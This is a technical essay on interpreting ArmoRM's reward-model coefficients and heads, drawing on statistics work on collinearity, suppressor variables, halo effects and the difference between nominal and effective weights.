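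Wainer also argued that equal weights usually predict almost as well as the best ones. He considered $k$ independent predictors whose true coefficients are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and calculated that setting them all to 0.5 would lose an expected $k/96$ of the variance. His calculation leaves out a factor of two, but the correct figure, $k/48$, is still modest at about 6% for three predictors. His argument requires that every predictor has the correct sign, and the predictors should correlate positively with one another.

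Dawes collected evidence from five prediction studies. He and Bernard Corrigan had generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only the signs. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the outcome.

| Outcome predicted | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression weights, on new data | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
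| Student grades, predictions from Illinois | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, predictions from Oregon | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the regression weights on new data in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. Two of those three used the same 90 students, so they are not independent. The exception, the study of neurosis and psychosis, had by far the most data per predictor, with 861 patients and 11 predictors. The grade studies had only nine students per predictor, and Dawes says regression weights need at least 15 or 20 observations per predictor to outperform equal weights.

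ArmoRM resembles the exception, since it has roughly a million pairs for 19 heads. Its gate also beat fixed weights on RewardBench, so some changes in the coefficients do affect its decisions. Wainer's and Dawes's results therefore don't imply that ArmoRM could do without its gate. But many sets of weights near the best one predict almost equally well, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum", so high accuracy is poor evidence for any particular coefficient.

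### When equivalent coefficients stop being equivalent

Some uses of a reward model don't require a unique answer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalises this by grouping together reward functions that would produce the same data from a given source. Even unlimited data from that source can only narrow the choice to one group. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every member of the group leads to the same result. When the heads are collinear, ranking responses like those in the training data nearly meets this condition because A and B usually agree, but reading the coefficients does not meet it.

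Their theorems concern the reward function as a whole, which for a reward model corresponds to the overall score. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the probability of each choice determines the difference between the two scores. Choices without any noise determine only which score is higher, so even the scale of the scores remains unknown. ArmoRM adds further ambiguity because, if its heads are collinear, several sets of coefficients could fit even data that fixed every difference in overall score.

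Skalse and colleagues also show that harmless ambiguity in a reward function can become harmful in a new environment. They study an agent that moves between states, where the reward can depend on the state it reaches. Two reward functions can be interchangeable in training but differ almost without limit once the same actions have different consequences. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a reward model that rates finished responses, which is a simpler case, but collinear heads create a similar danger.

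Suppose a language model trained against the reward model begins to write responses on which the correlation between the two heads falls from 0.95 to zero. A and B then rank 34% of pairs differently instead of 6%. If the first response in a pair scores 1 higher on the first head and 1 lower on the second head, A scores it 0.6 higher overall than the second response, and B scores it 0.6 lower. Such a pair would be more than six standard deviations from the average in the original data, so training would have given almost no information about it. A developer who expects such responses has a practical reason to care which coefficients the model has, even though they made little difference on the original data.

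### A large weight on a head unrelated to quality

Collinear heads at least share some information about quality. A head can also get a large coefficient without carrying any. Suppose that

$$r_1=\text{quality}+\text{noise},\qquad r_2=\text{noise}.$$

The best score is $r_1-r_2$, which recovers quality exactly. The second head gets a coefficient of −1, as large in absolute value as the first head's, although ranking responses by $r_2$ alone would be no better than guessing. Statisticians call $r_2$ a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn neuroscientists against treating a classifier's weights as a map of where a brain signal comes from. They argue that the two non-zero weights show only that at least one of the two channels contains the signal.

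ArmoRM's verbosity correction deliberately uses the verbosity head in much the same way, to cancel undeserved credit for length. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes the same effect for protected attributes, such as a person's sex. High importance on such an attribute may only mean that the model is removing the attribute's influence from other inputs.

A head unrelated to quality can improve a prediction of quality. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this as collider bias, a statistical association that appears between two causes once their common effect is known. Here, quality and noise both affect $r_1$. If two responses both have $r_1=0.7$, but the noise is 0.3 in one and 0.1 in the other, their qualities are 0.4 and 0.6. Among responses with the same $r_1$, a higher $r_2$ therefore means lower quality, even though $r_2$ is unrelated to quality across all responses.

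Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived a general formula for a two-class version of this problem with normally distributed noise. If the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the best weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\rho\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

The suppressor's weight is small if the noises are nearly uncorrelated and positive if they are negatively correlated. It can also be larger than the informative input's weight, and is twice as large in an example from Haufe and colleagues. In that example, the informative input alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct class, and the suppressor alone has a correlation of 0.04. Combining them with weights of 1 and 2 raises the correlation to 0.92.

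### What non-negative gate weights prevent

ArmoRM's gate weights cannot be negative, so the gate cannot form $r_1-r_2$; only the verbosity coefficient can be negative. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ were the only two heads, the best choice would be to put all the weight on $r_1$. The constraint keeps weight off the uninformative head, $r_2$, but leaves the noise in the score.

The constraint still allows suppressors with positive weights. If $r_2$ were minus the noise, gate weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would cancel the noise and leave half the quality, which ranks responses perfectly. A head that scores elaborate responses lower could get weight this way if other heads overrate them for reasons the verbosity correction misses. The code-complexity head might be such a suppressor on the synonym question, but the demonstration gives too few numbers to check.

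Non-negative weights do not solve the problem of collinear heads either. Both (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) are valid gate weights. With only two heads, the softmax fixes the sum of the weights at 1 and $\beta$ absorbs the scale, so the gate learns only the split between the heads, which is what the data determine least well. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, a study of how the brain represents images, fitted non-negative weights to responses to 96 images and had the same problem. Correlations between the predictors made the weights less stable but did not reduce the model's performance.

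### Covariance as an alternative

Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights of a linear model into covariances with its output. For a reward model, the equivalent for head $i$ is

$$a_i=\operatorname{Cov}\Big(d_i,\;\sum_j c_j\,d_j\Big),$$

the covariance between the head's score differences and the differences in overall score. In the suppressor example, $a_2$ is zero, because noise is unrelated to quality. In the collinear example, A's coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 become covariances of 0.99 and 0.96, and B's become 0.96 and 0.99. The apparent disagreement between the models almost disappears.

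Similarly, in real brain data, Haufe and colleagues often obtained considerably different weights from recordings of the same person in the same session, while the covariances stayed relatively stable. In scalp electrode recordings, a single source in the brain accounted for each covariance map almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.27 to 0.56 for the weights.

Unlike coefficients, covariances don't show which heads the model uses to calculate the overall score, only which heads rise and fall with it. If the coefficients are 1 and 0, the second head doesn't affect the overall score, but its covariance with the score is still 0.95 because it moves with the first head. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) makes a similar distinction between importance as influence on a model's decision and importance as a statistical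 relation to what the model predicts.

A suppressor is important only in the first sense. Wilming and colleagues show that shuffling its values makes predictions worse, so a shuffling test will rate it as important. That is the right result for a developer who wants to know whether the model relies on the head, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether annotators value the quality the head is named after.

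Measures that consider each input separately can also mislead, as in an example from *cc-Shapley* where two inputs each appear unimportant alone but matter in combination. ArmoRM's heads cannot interact in this way on a single prompt, because the overall score is a sum of their contributions, but they can across prompts, because the gate changes the coefficients. Computing covariances separately for each kind of prompt is therefore safer.

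### Refitting to find the stable coefficients

The data still determine a coefficient when its head varies independently of the others. For safety and helpfulness, that requires some pairs that differ mainly in safety and others that differ mainly in helpfulness. Pairs in which the safer response is always the less helpful one would not be enough, because a strong negative correlation leaves as much ambiguity as a strong positive one. The sign of the correlation only changes which combination of the coefficients the data determine.

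A developer can first check for collinearity using only the head scores, by linearly regressing each head's score differences on those of all the other heads and recording the share of variance explained, $R_i^2$. In ordinary regression, collinearity multiplies the sampling variance of head $i$'s coefficient by $1/(1-R_i^2)$. For two heads correlated at 0.95, this factor is about 10.

The more direct check is to train the gate repeatedly and see which coefficients come out the same. A user with only the released ArmoRM has one set of coefficients and cannot observe this variation. Retraining is cheap, however. Wang and colleagues trained the gate for 10,000 steps on batches of 1,024 pairs, about ten passes through the data. Because they had saved the backbone's features beforehand, a run took only minutes, and 20 repetitions would take under three and a half hours. A developer could proceed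 as follows:

1. Keep the backbone and heads fixed, and set aside test prompts with several responses each.
2. Retrain the gate several times on the original data, changing only the random seed.
3. Retrain it several more times on resampled data. Draw prompts at random with replacement, and keep all pairs for a prompt together, since they are not independent.
4. For every version, record the coefficients on the test prompts, the totals for groups of collinear heads, and the ranking of the responses.
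5. Compare the spread of each coefficient with the spread of its group's total, and count how many pairs the versions rank differently.

Varying the seed matters because training can magnify small random differences. The gradient for each head's raw gate output is proportional to that head's current gate weight. If two identical heads both help to predict preferences, the one that starts with slightly more weight can therefore gain weight faster, even though it predicts no better. Resampling, by contrast, tests how much the coefficients depend on which prompts happened to be in the data.

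If a coefficient varies widely while its group total and the rankings stay the same, only the total is worth interpreting. If the rankings on some prompts vary as well, there is too little data to determine the model's decisions on those prompts, and its overall score is less trustworthy there too.

A coefficient can be stable without being meaningful, because the training procedure can produce the same arbitrary split every time. With two identical heads, a penalty on large coefficients will always divide the weight evenly. ArmoRM's gating temperature has a similar effect, so the refitting check should include runs with other settings. Haufe and colleagues warn that such penalties, though often necessary when data are scarce, do not make weights easier to interpret. A suppressor would also pass the refitting check, since its coefficient would be −1 on every run. Comparing the head's scores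 directly with annotators' choices would reveal it.

Refitting also takes the heads as given. To include their uncertainty, a developer would resample the rating data and fit the heads again.

If an unstable coefficient matters for some purpose, the developer needs different data, in which the collinear heads vary separately. For helpfulness and verbosity, that could mean asking annotators to compare short and long responses of equal substance. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture also suggests dropping one of the collinear predictors, and the predictions are the same whichever one is dropped. The remaining head then takes on the whole group's weight. A model that kept UltraFeedback's truthfulness head could therefore make nearly the same decisions as one that kept HelpSteer's correctness head, even though their coefficients would attribute those decisions to different objectives.

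## Do the heads measure what their names say?

A coefficient of 0.3 on honesty is informative only if the honesty head measures honesty. Refitting the gate can show whether the coefficient is stable, but not what the head responds to. Whether the head measures honesty depends on the ratings it was trained on, and on whether the patterns it learned hold for the responses it later scores.

### One impression, several ratings

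People who rate something on several qualities often let a general impression influence all the ratings, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of it in human raters from as early as 1920. An annotator who likes an answer may rate it as clearer and more correct than it is. A head trained on such ratings learns to predict the general impression, even if it is named after a single quality.

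Correlated ratings alone don't prove a halo effect, because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once. The ratings used to train ArmoRM's HelpSteer heads give some idea of how much of the correlation is halo. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people rated 37,120 responses on five attributes. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the same group at NVIDIA, used about 1,000 people and at least three annotators per response instead of one. The table shows each attribute's correlation with helpfulness and how well two HelpSteer2 annotators agreed on the same attribute (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

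| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

In HelpSteer, the other four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness. The other three ratings add almost nothing to this, even though coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness.

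The agreement figures help separate halo from real similarity. If two annotators agree at 0.79, the average of three annotators has a reliability of about 3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92. If helpfulness and correctness were the same quality, and annotators made unrelated errors when rating them, the two averages would correlate at about 0.92. The actual correlation is 0.94, which suggests that annotators who overrate one attribute also overrate the other. But the margin is small, and shared errors can have causes other than halo. For example, an annotator who misses a factual mistake will rate both attributes too high.

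The original HelpSteer ratings, which were used to train ArmoRM, may be worse in this respect. Each rating came from a single annotator, so that person's errors were not reduced by averaging. In the first round of HelpSteer2, which used guidelines derived from HelpSteer's, agreement between two annotators on helpfulness was only 0.47. If HelpSteer's annotators agreed no better, much of the 0.85 correlation between helpfulness and correctness would come from errors that the same person made in both ratings.

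Complexity and verbosity correlate only weakly with helpfulness, so annotators did not just give the same rating on all five attributes. A coefficient on verbosity is therefore more likely to reflect verbosity than the split between helpfulness and correctness is to reflect a real difference between those two.

### When a language model does the rating

GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, ArmoRM's largest source of ratings. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a separate scoring guide for each of four aspects and asked it to justify each score in writing. They also had it score four responses to the same prompt together, to keep its standards consistent. GPT-4 could still favour the same response on all four aspects.

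Some correlation between the aspects would be genuine, because the responses came from 17 models ranging from Pythia-12B to GPT-4, and a stronger model is likely to be both more truthful and more helpful. Cui and colleagues also instructed the models to follow principles aimed at particular aspects, such as honesty, which should make the aspects vary more independently. Anyone can calculate the correlations from the released ratings, and a user of ArmoRM should do so before interpreting separate coefficients for truthfulness and honesty.

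One of their experiments offers indirect evidence. They trained one reward model on the average of the four aspect ratings and another on GPT-4's overall score. The two models' accuracies differed by at most one percentage point on three of four preference benchmarks and by 3.2 points on the fourth. A strong general judgement behind all the ratings would produce such similar results, but both models also learned from the same human preference data, which would make them similar anyway.

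Studies of other language-model judges have measured the overlap between criteria. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that explain many ratings, to 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o. Correctness (0.81), completeness (0.84) and style (0.81) all had high loadings on one factor. The full set of loadings implies correlations of 0.81 to 0.90 between these three criteria, but only about 0.18 between correctness and safety. GPT-4o's style and correctness scores apparently measured nearly the same thing, while its safety scores measured something separate.

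Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found that criteria overlapped even more on the same benchmark, Arena-Hard Auto. Averaged over four judge models, the rank correlations between most pairs of the five criteria were above 0.93. If these correlations use each model's average scores, they may overstate the overlap in single judgements, because averaging over many prompts removes noise. The judges also gave all their scores in a single pass, which makes a halo effect more likely. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the numbers considerably but preserved the ranking of the models.

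Feuer and colleagues also tested how well ratings on the five criteria explained each judge's overall verdict. The ratings explained 74% of the variance in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only about 10% to 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode. A judge can therefore give nearly interchangeable ratings on named criteria and still base its verdict on something else.

More recent work suggests that the collapse is common but varies in strength. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models rate answers to health questions for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Accounting for 95% of the variation in scores took four independent directions for human ratings, but three or fewer for 11 of the 14 models. The number of directions hardly predicted a model's agreement with people (a correlation of 0.12), so criteria that vary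 separately may still not match the ones people use.

Human raters have this problem too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in the essay scores of 12 language models. He used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity, then checked whether the remaining errors on different criteria were correlated. In an initial comparison, the models appeared to show at least as much halo as trained human raters, but when he compared them on the same scoring scheme, he found no credible evidence that the models showed more. Asking the models to score each criterion in a separate call halved the halo.

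*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) found that most pairs of criteria had correlations near zero in a language model's 2,000 ratings of tutoring feedback, while several criteria were positively correlated in 200 human ratings. Near-zero correlations do not prove that the language model measured each criterion well, since random ratings would also be uncorrelated.

### Heads can be more alike than their ratings

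Even perfectly separate ratings would not guarantee separate heads. All of ArmoRM's heads read the same features, and these come from a backbone trained to predict which response people prefer. Suppose two ratings both depend on general quality, $q$, and on something specific:

$$\rho_1=q+e_1,\qquad \rho_2=q+e_2,$$

where $q$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and have equal variance. The ratings then correlate at 0.5. If the features contain only $q$, the best prediction of either rating is the same multiple of $q$, and the two heads correlate at 1. Real features contain more than that, but any specific quality that they represent poorly will be replaced in the head's output by whatever correlates with it.

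Some of ArmoRM's heads may partly measure verbosity rather than what their names say. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report that most of the heads correlate highly with verbosity, whereas HelpSteer annotators' ratings of helpfulness and verbosity correlated at only 0.26. These correlations come from different sets of responses, so the comparison is only suggestive.

HelpSteer2 argues that rating verbosity explicitly helps a reward model distinguish it from quality. This may be true of the HelpSteer2 reward models, which learned the attributes together with the rest of the network. It cannot work this way in ArmoRM. The backbone is frozen and each head is a separate regression, so adding a verbosity head does not change the helpfulness head's weights.

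### The code heads on text without code

ArmoRM's five code heads learned only from CodeUltraFeedback but also score responses without code, such as a list of synonyms. What such a score means depends on how the features of ordinary text relate to those of code. The features of a response can be split into a part $f_\parallel$, along directions in which the coding examples varied, and a remainder $f_\perp$:

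$$r_{\text{code}}=w^\top f_\parallel+w^\top f_\perp .$$

The ratings determine the head's weights $w$ for the first part. They provide almost no information about the weights for the second part, so its contribution depends on details of the fitting procedure.

The first part may dominate and carry something general. Complex code and elaborate prose might activate similar features, in which case the code-complexity head would measure complexity of any kind. Or the head may have learned to recognise competent answers, because they got higher ratings in the coding data too. Either guess would explain why the gate gives the head so much weight on a question about synonyms, but neither has been tested. The second part could also dominate, which would make the score on ordinary text mostly an accident that helps with some prompts.

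A simple check is to average the gate weights over a few thousand prompts without code and compare them with the averages for coding prompts. The gate's only input is the prompt, so this requires no responses or ratings. If code complexity gets well above an even share (0.053) on the prompts without code, the synonym question is typical and the gate uses the head for more than code. If it gets much less, the demonstration used an unusual prompt. The averages would not show what the head measures.

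A developer could learn more by removing the five code heads, retraining the gate on the remaining 14 and testing it on preference pairs without code. Removing any five heads might lower accuracy a little, so the developer should also test gates that lack five other heads. If accuracy falls more without the code heads, they carried information about ordinary text that the others lack. If accuracy stays the same, the others can replace them, and the developer could check which heads gain weight. A shift to HelpSteer's complexity head would support the complexity hypothesis, and a shift to heads such as UltraFeedback's overall score would support general quality. Collinear heads can share weight arbitrarily, so the shift should appear in several training runs before anyone relies on it.

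Another version would replace the five heads with constants instead of removing them. If the gate still gave them a lot of weight on ordinary prompts, the original weight may have served mainly to narrow the differences between overall scores, and the code ratings would have mattered little.

Other heads have the same problem in reverse. HelpSteer's verbosity head has to score long responses, code and the styles of many other models, although its own training data contained few or none of them. HelpSteer's prompts came from eight categories, such as summarisation and brainstorming, and none was coding. A single 43-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, which averaged only 497 characters, while those in HelpSteer2 were three times as long. Errors in the verbosity head also affect the other objectives, because ArmoRM uses it to correct them all for length.

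Heads can also become useful for reasons unrelated to their names. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) tested a similar reward model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, on pairs in which people had chosen the response better suited to a particular user. On the easy pairs, which often set a personalised answer against a general one, picking the response with the higher verbosity score matched people's choices notably often. Overall, though, none of the five attributes correlated much with those choices. A gate trained only on the easy pairs might still learn to give verbosity a large coefficient, and a reader would conclude that these users wanted longer answers.

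### What a score can carry besides its concept

A head may track its concept well and still carry other information. Researchers who study concept bottleneck models call this leakage. These networks first predict named concepts, then use only those predictions to produce an answer. The predictions are usually continuous numbers, and small differences between them can carry information that the concept itself doesn't.

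ArmoRM's safety head could leak in this way. Its training ratings were only 0 or 1, but its output can take any value. In an invented example that ignores the verbosity correction, suppose two harmless answers to a cooking question get safety scores of 0.97 for the better-written one and 0.93 for the other. With a gate weight of 0.2, the safety head adds 0.008 to the better answer's lead. With the scaling factor at its starting value of 100, that corresponds to a preference probability of 69%. Training would then favor putting gate weight on safety for cooking questions, although both answers are completely safe.

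ArmoRM's developers trained the heads and froze them before training the gate, so the preference loss could not change them, but the gate can still use whatever information the heads already carry. The backbone had learned to predict preferences before the heads were attached, so its features probably contain plenty of information about general quality.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted preferences better than chance using only the surface form of responses. Their predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of conversations used to compare chatbots. A head that responded only to formatting and length might therefore seem to predict human choices reasonably well.

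A test for leakage uses pairs of responses that annotators rated the same on the head's concept. If the head's scores still predict which response people prefer, they reflect something the ratings don't capture. Part of this could be real variation in the concept that a coarse rating scale hides. Averaging ratings over several annotators gives finer values, which would reduce that ambiguity.

Leakage may help someone who needs only a ranking, because the extra information can make the overall score more accurate. But it can mislead someone who sees a large coefficient on safety and concludes that the model treated the prompt as dangerous.

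### Testing one head at a time

A tester first needs to know which output is which. The released model returns 19 numbers without names. The code on Wang and colleagues' model card names them by position, using a typed list in which code complexity is 15th. Someone who uses a different list or order will put plausible names on the wrong outputs and get no error message.

The model card's comparison with HelpSteer ratings is weak evidence that the first five names are in the right order, because coherence is high and verbosity low, as in the dataset. It provides almost no evidence that the heads work. For this one response, the heads' predictions miss the actual ratings by a total of 2.19 points, slightly more than the 2.10 points from always predicting the HelpSteer averages, whatever the text.

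The right test uses pairs of responses that differ clearly on one rated attribute and hardly at all on the others. A correctness head, for example, should score the more correct response higher when the two are equally verbose and coherent. Ordinary preference pairs can't show whether a head measures its own attribute, because the preferred response is usually better in several ways, and any head that tracks general quality will score it higher.

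Every head should score every set of pairs, not only those for its own attribute. If a correctness head is right on 75% of the correctness pairs but the verbosity head is right on 80% of them, the 75% does not show that the correctness head measures correctness. The correctness head should also stay close to 50% on pairs that differ only in verbosity. Psychologists call this discriminant validity, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions whether language-model judges have it, since they often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

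HelpSteer2 is a good source of pairs for the five attributes it shares with ArmoRM. People rated two responses to each of its 10,681 prompts, and ArmoRM did not train on these ratings. HelpSteer2 also excludes prompts that contain code, so it could be used to test the code heads on other kinds of text. If the code-complexity head preferred the more complex response in pairs that differ only in complexity, that would suggest it measures complexity in general. However, ArmoRM may have seen some of the prompts before, because both HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared ChatGPT conversations.

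The attributes that most need this test are the hardest to test. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness both have a standard deviation of 1.27 and correlate at 0.943, so the difference between a response's two ratings has a standard deviation of only

$$1.27\times\sqrt{2\,(1-0.943)}\approx 0.43 .$$

If two responses differ by two points in helpfulness but not at all in correctness, the difference between the helpfulness and correctness scores changes by two points from one response to the other. That is more than three standard deviations if the two responses vary independently, so such pairs will be rare. For helpfulness and verbosity, a two-point change is only about one standard deviation, so pairs that differ in helpfulness but not in verbosity should be common.

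Noisy ratings can also make a head look less accurate than it is. When two annotators agree on coherence at only 0.43, some of the pairs that seem to differ in coherence don't, and even a perfect head would get about half of those wrong. Language-model ratings may not help. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found them less reliable on HelpSteer2 for coherence (0.40 to 0.68) than for helpfulness and complexity (0.66 to 0.89). With only 100 pairs, an accuracy near 50% also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and halving that margin takes 400 pairs.

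If suitable pairs are scarce, a tester can write them. Chen and colleagues require a valid judge to change its judgment after a small edit that alters the quality being measured, and to keep it after an edit that doesn't. To test an honesty head, the tester could take an answer that admits uncertainty about a medical treatment and change "may help some patients" to "cures patients". The head's score should fall, but it should hardly change if the tester instead makes the sentence more formal or adds a harmless detail.

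Testing a head with only one kind of edit is not enough. Chen and colleagues distinguish claims that are too broad from claims that are too confident, and all seven judges they tested were more sensitive to the same fault. An honesty head might likewise respond to excessive confidence but not to a false generalisation, and its coefficient would then be about confidence.

A head that passes the test on one kind of prompt may not measure what it is named for on another. The code-complexity head could pass on programming questions, where its training data came from, and fail on requests for synonyms. Since the gate changes the coefficients from prompt to prompt, a tester needs pairs from the kinds of prompts whose coefficients someone plans to interpret.

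## Does a large coefficient show which objective decided a comparison?

ArmoRM's gate reads only the prompt, so both responses in a comparison get the same coefficients. Replacing the losing response with one good enough to win would leave every coefficient unchanged. The coefficients alone therefore cannot explain why one response beat another. An explanation also needs the head scores, which are the only inputs to the overall score that differ between the responses.

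Each objective's contribution difference, $c_i d_i$, is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the two responses' scores on that objective. These contribution differences add up exactly to the winner's lead in overall score.

### One comparison, worked through

An invented model with three heads gives safety half of the total weight for one prompt. Each difference below is the winning response's score on a head minus the losing response's.

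| Objective | Coefficient | Head-score difference | Contribution difference | Lead without this head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 | −0.005 |
| Code complexity | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.010 | 0.035 |
| All three | 1.0 | | 0.025 | |

Safety has the largest coefficient, but the responses are almost equally safe. Without the safety head, the same response still wins by 0.020. Without the helpfulness head, the other response wins by 0.005. Helpfulness decided this comparison, although its coefficient is little more than half of safety's.

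Contributions to a single response's score would be less informative than contribution differences, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of zero for each objective. A developer could add 1 to every safety score without changing any ranking, and safety would then contribute 0.5 more to both responses. This would change the percentage of each score that comes from safety but not the contribution differences. Percentages of the lead avoid this problem, but they can be negative or exceed 100% because some contribution differences are negative. In the example, helpfulness accounts for 120% of the lead, safety for 20% and code complexity for −40%.

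Removing a head here means setting its coefficient to zero. A tester could also rescale the remaining coefficients to add up to 1 again. Rescaling never changes the winner, because it multiplies the whole lead by a positive number, but it does change the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the winner. With the safety head removed, rescaling would double the lead from 0.020 to 0.040. At ArmoRM's initial scaling factor of 100, the probability would be 98% with rescaling and 88% without it, compared with 92% for the original model. A tester who measures changes in probability therefore needs to report whether the coefficients were rescaled.

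### Comparisons with no deciding objective, or several

If the winner's lead is $D$, removing head $i$ reverses the result exactly when

$$c_i d_i > D .$$

Removing a head reverses the result only if its contribution difference is larger than the whole lead, which requires the other heads' combined contribution to be higher for the loser. A comparison may have no such head, or several. If three heads each contribute 0.010 to a lead of 0.030, removing any one still leaves the winner ahead by 0.020. If the contribution differences are 0.030, 0.030 and −0.040, the lead is 0.020, and removing either of the first two heads reverses the result.

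Reinforcement learning researchers have long used similar differences to explain why an agent chose one action over another. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Juozapaitis, Erwig and their colleagues with two of these methods, which split the agent's expected reward into understandable types. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) gives their formulas. A reward difference explanation lists, for each type of reward, how much more the agent expects from the chosen action than from the alternative. A minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of the chosen action's advantages that outweighs all its disadvantages.

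In the three-head example, the only disadvantage is 0.010 on code complexity. Helpfulness alone outweighs it, so helpfulness is the minimal sufficient explanation. But an objective can be sufficient without being necessary. If three heads each contribute 0.010 in the winner's favor and none opposes it, any one of them would be enough for that response to win, but the response would also win without that head. Someone who asks which objective decided a comparison therefore has to choose whether "decided" means sufficient or necessary.

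People seem to understand explanations of this kind. In a user study in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants judged an agent's preferences more accurately when they saw its rewards broken down by type, both in Pacman and in a highway-driving task. The reward types were events such as eating a normal pill, so their labels were correct by design. A reader of ArmoRM's contribution differences still has to check that each head measures the objective it is named after.

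### Nominal and effective weight

A single comparison may be unusual, so a developer often wants to know how much an objective matters over thousands of comparisons. Psychologists faced this question with tests that combine several parts into a total score. They call the number that multiplies a part its nominal weight. A part's effective weight is its share of the variance in the total, which depends on its nominal weight, how much its scores vary and how they correlate with scores on the other parts.

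For a reward model, let $C_i = c_i d_i$ be the contribution difference of head $i$ and $D$ the difference in overall score. If the order of the two responses in each pair is random, so that the average difference is zero, the effective weight is

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(C_i, D)}{\operatorname{Var}(D)}, \qquad \sum_i \varepsilon_i = 1 .$$

The formula still works when the coefficients vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose the score differences for the three heads in the example vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.02 for safety, 0.10 for helpfulness and 0.05 for code complexity. The standard deviations of the contribution differences are then 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01. Squaring these and dividing each by their sum gives effective weights of 9%, 82% and 9%. On prompts that often provoke dangerous answers, the standard deviation for safety might be 0.40. With the same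 coefficients, including 0.5 for safety, the effective weight of safety would then be 98%.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives an example with correlated parts. A university dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, each weighted one third. All three scores have the same variance, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7. The squared correlation with the total is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two. By the formula above, the effective weights are 23% for publications and 39% for each of the others, so a researcher could fairly complain that publications count for less than the dean announced.

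Published rankings show similar gaps between weight and importance. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the nominal weights ranged from 0.11 for school enrolment to 0.33 for income and life expectancy. Paruolo and colleagues estimated that holding enrolment fixed would reduce the variance of the index by 81% on average, compared with 84% for income, so enrolment was almost as important as income with a third of the weight. The indicators correlated so strongly that changing the weights would have made little difference to the ranking. Paruolo and colleagues also found that often no set of non-negative weights summing to 1 could give indicators the importance their developers stated. ArmoRM's gate weights are also non-negative and sum to 1, so a gate designed to give each objective a chosen importance might be unable to do so.

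An effective weight does not show whether the variation is useful. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, constructed an exam with 60% of the possible points in multiple-choice questions and 40% in free-response questions. The multiple-choice part accounts for 58% of the variance in students' true scores, but the free-response part accounts for 68% of the variance due to measurement error. A reward model's head could likewise have a large effective weight mainly because its scores are noisy.

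Effective weights don't solve the problem of collinear heads either. Models A and B made nearly the same decisions with coefficients of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and their effective weights are also about (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). As with the coefficients, only the total across the collinear heads is reliable.

Effective weights fail in another way for suppressors. A head that only cancels the noise in another head has an effective weight of zero, but if quality and noise vary equally, removing it would reverse a quarter of all decisions. ArmoRM's verbosity head is probably similar. The model's developers chose the correction to make corrected scores uncorrelated with verbosity, so the head's effective weight should be close to zero on the data they used. Removing its negative coefficient would still raise the scores of verbose responses.

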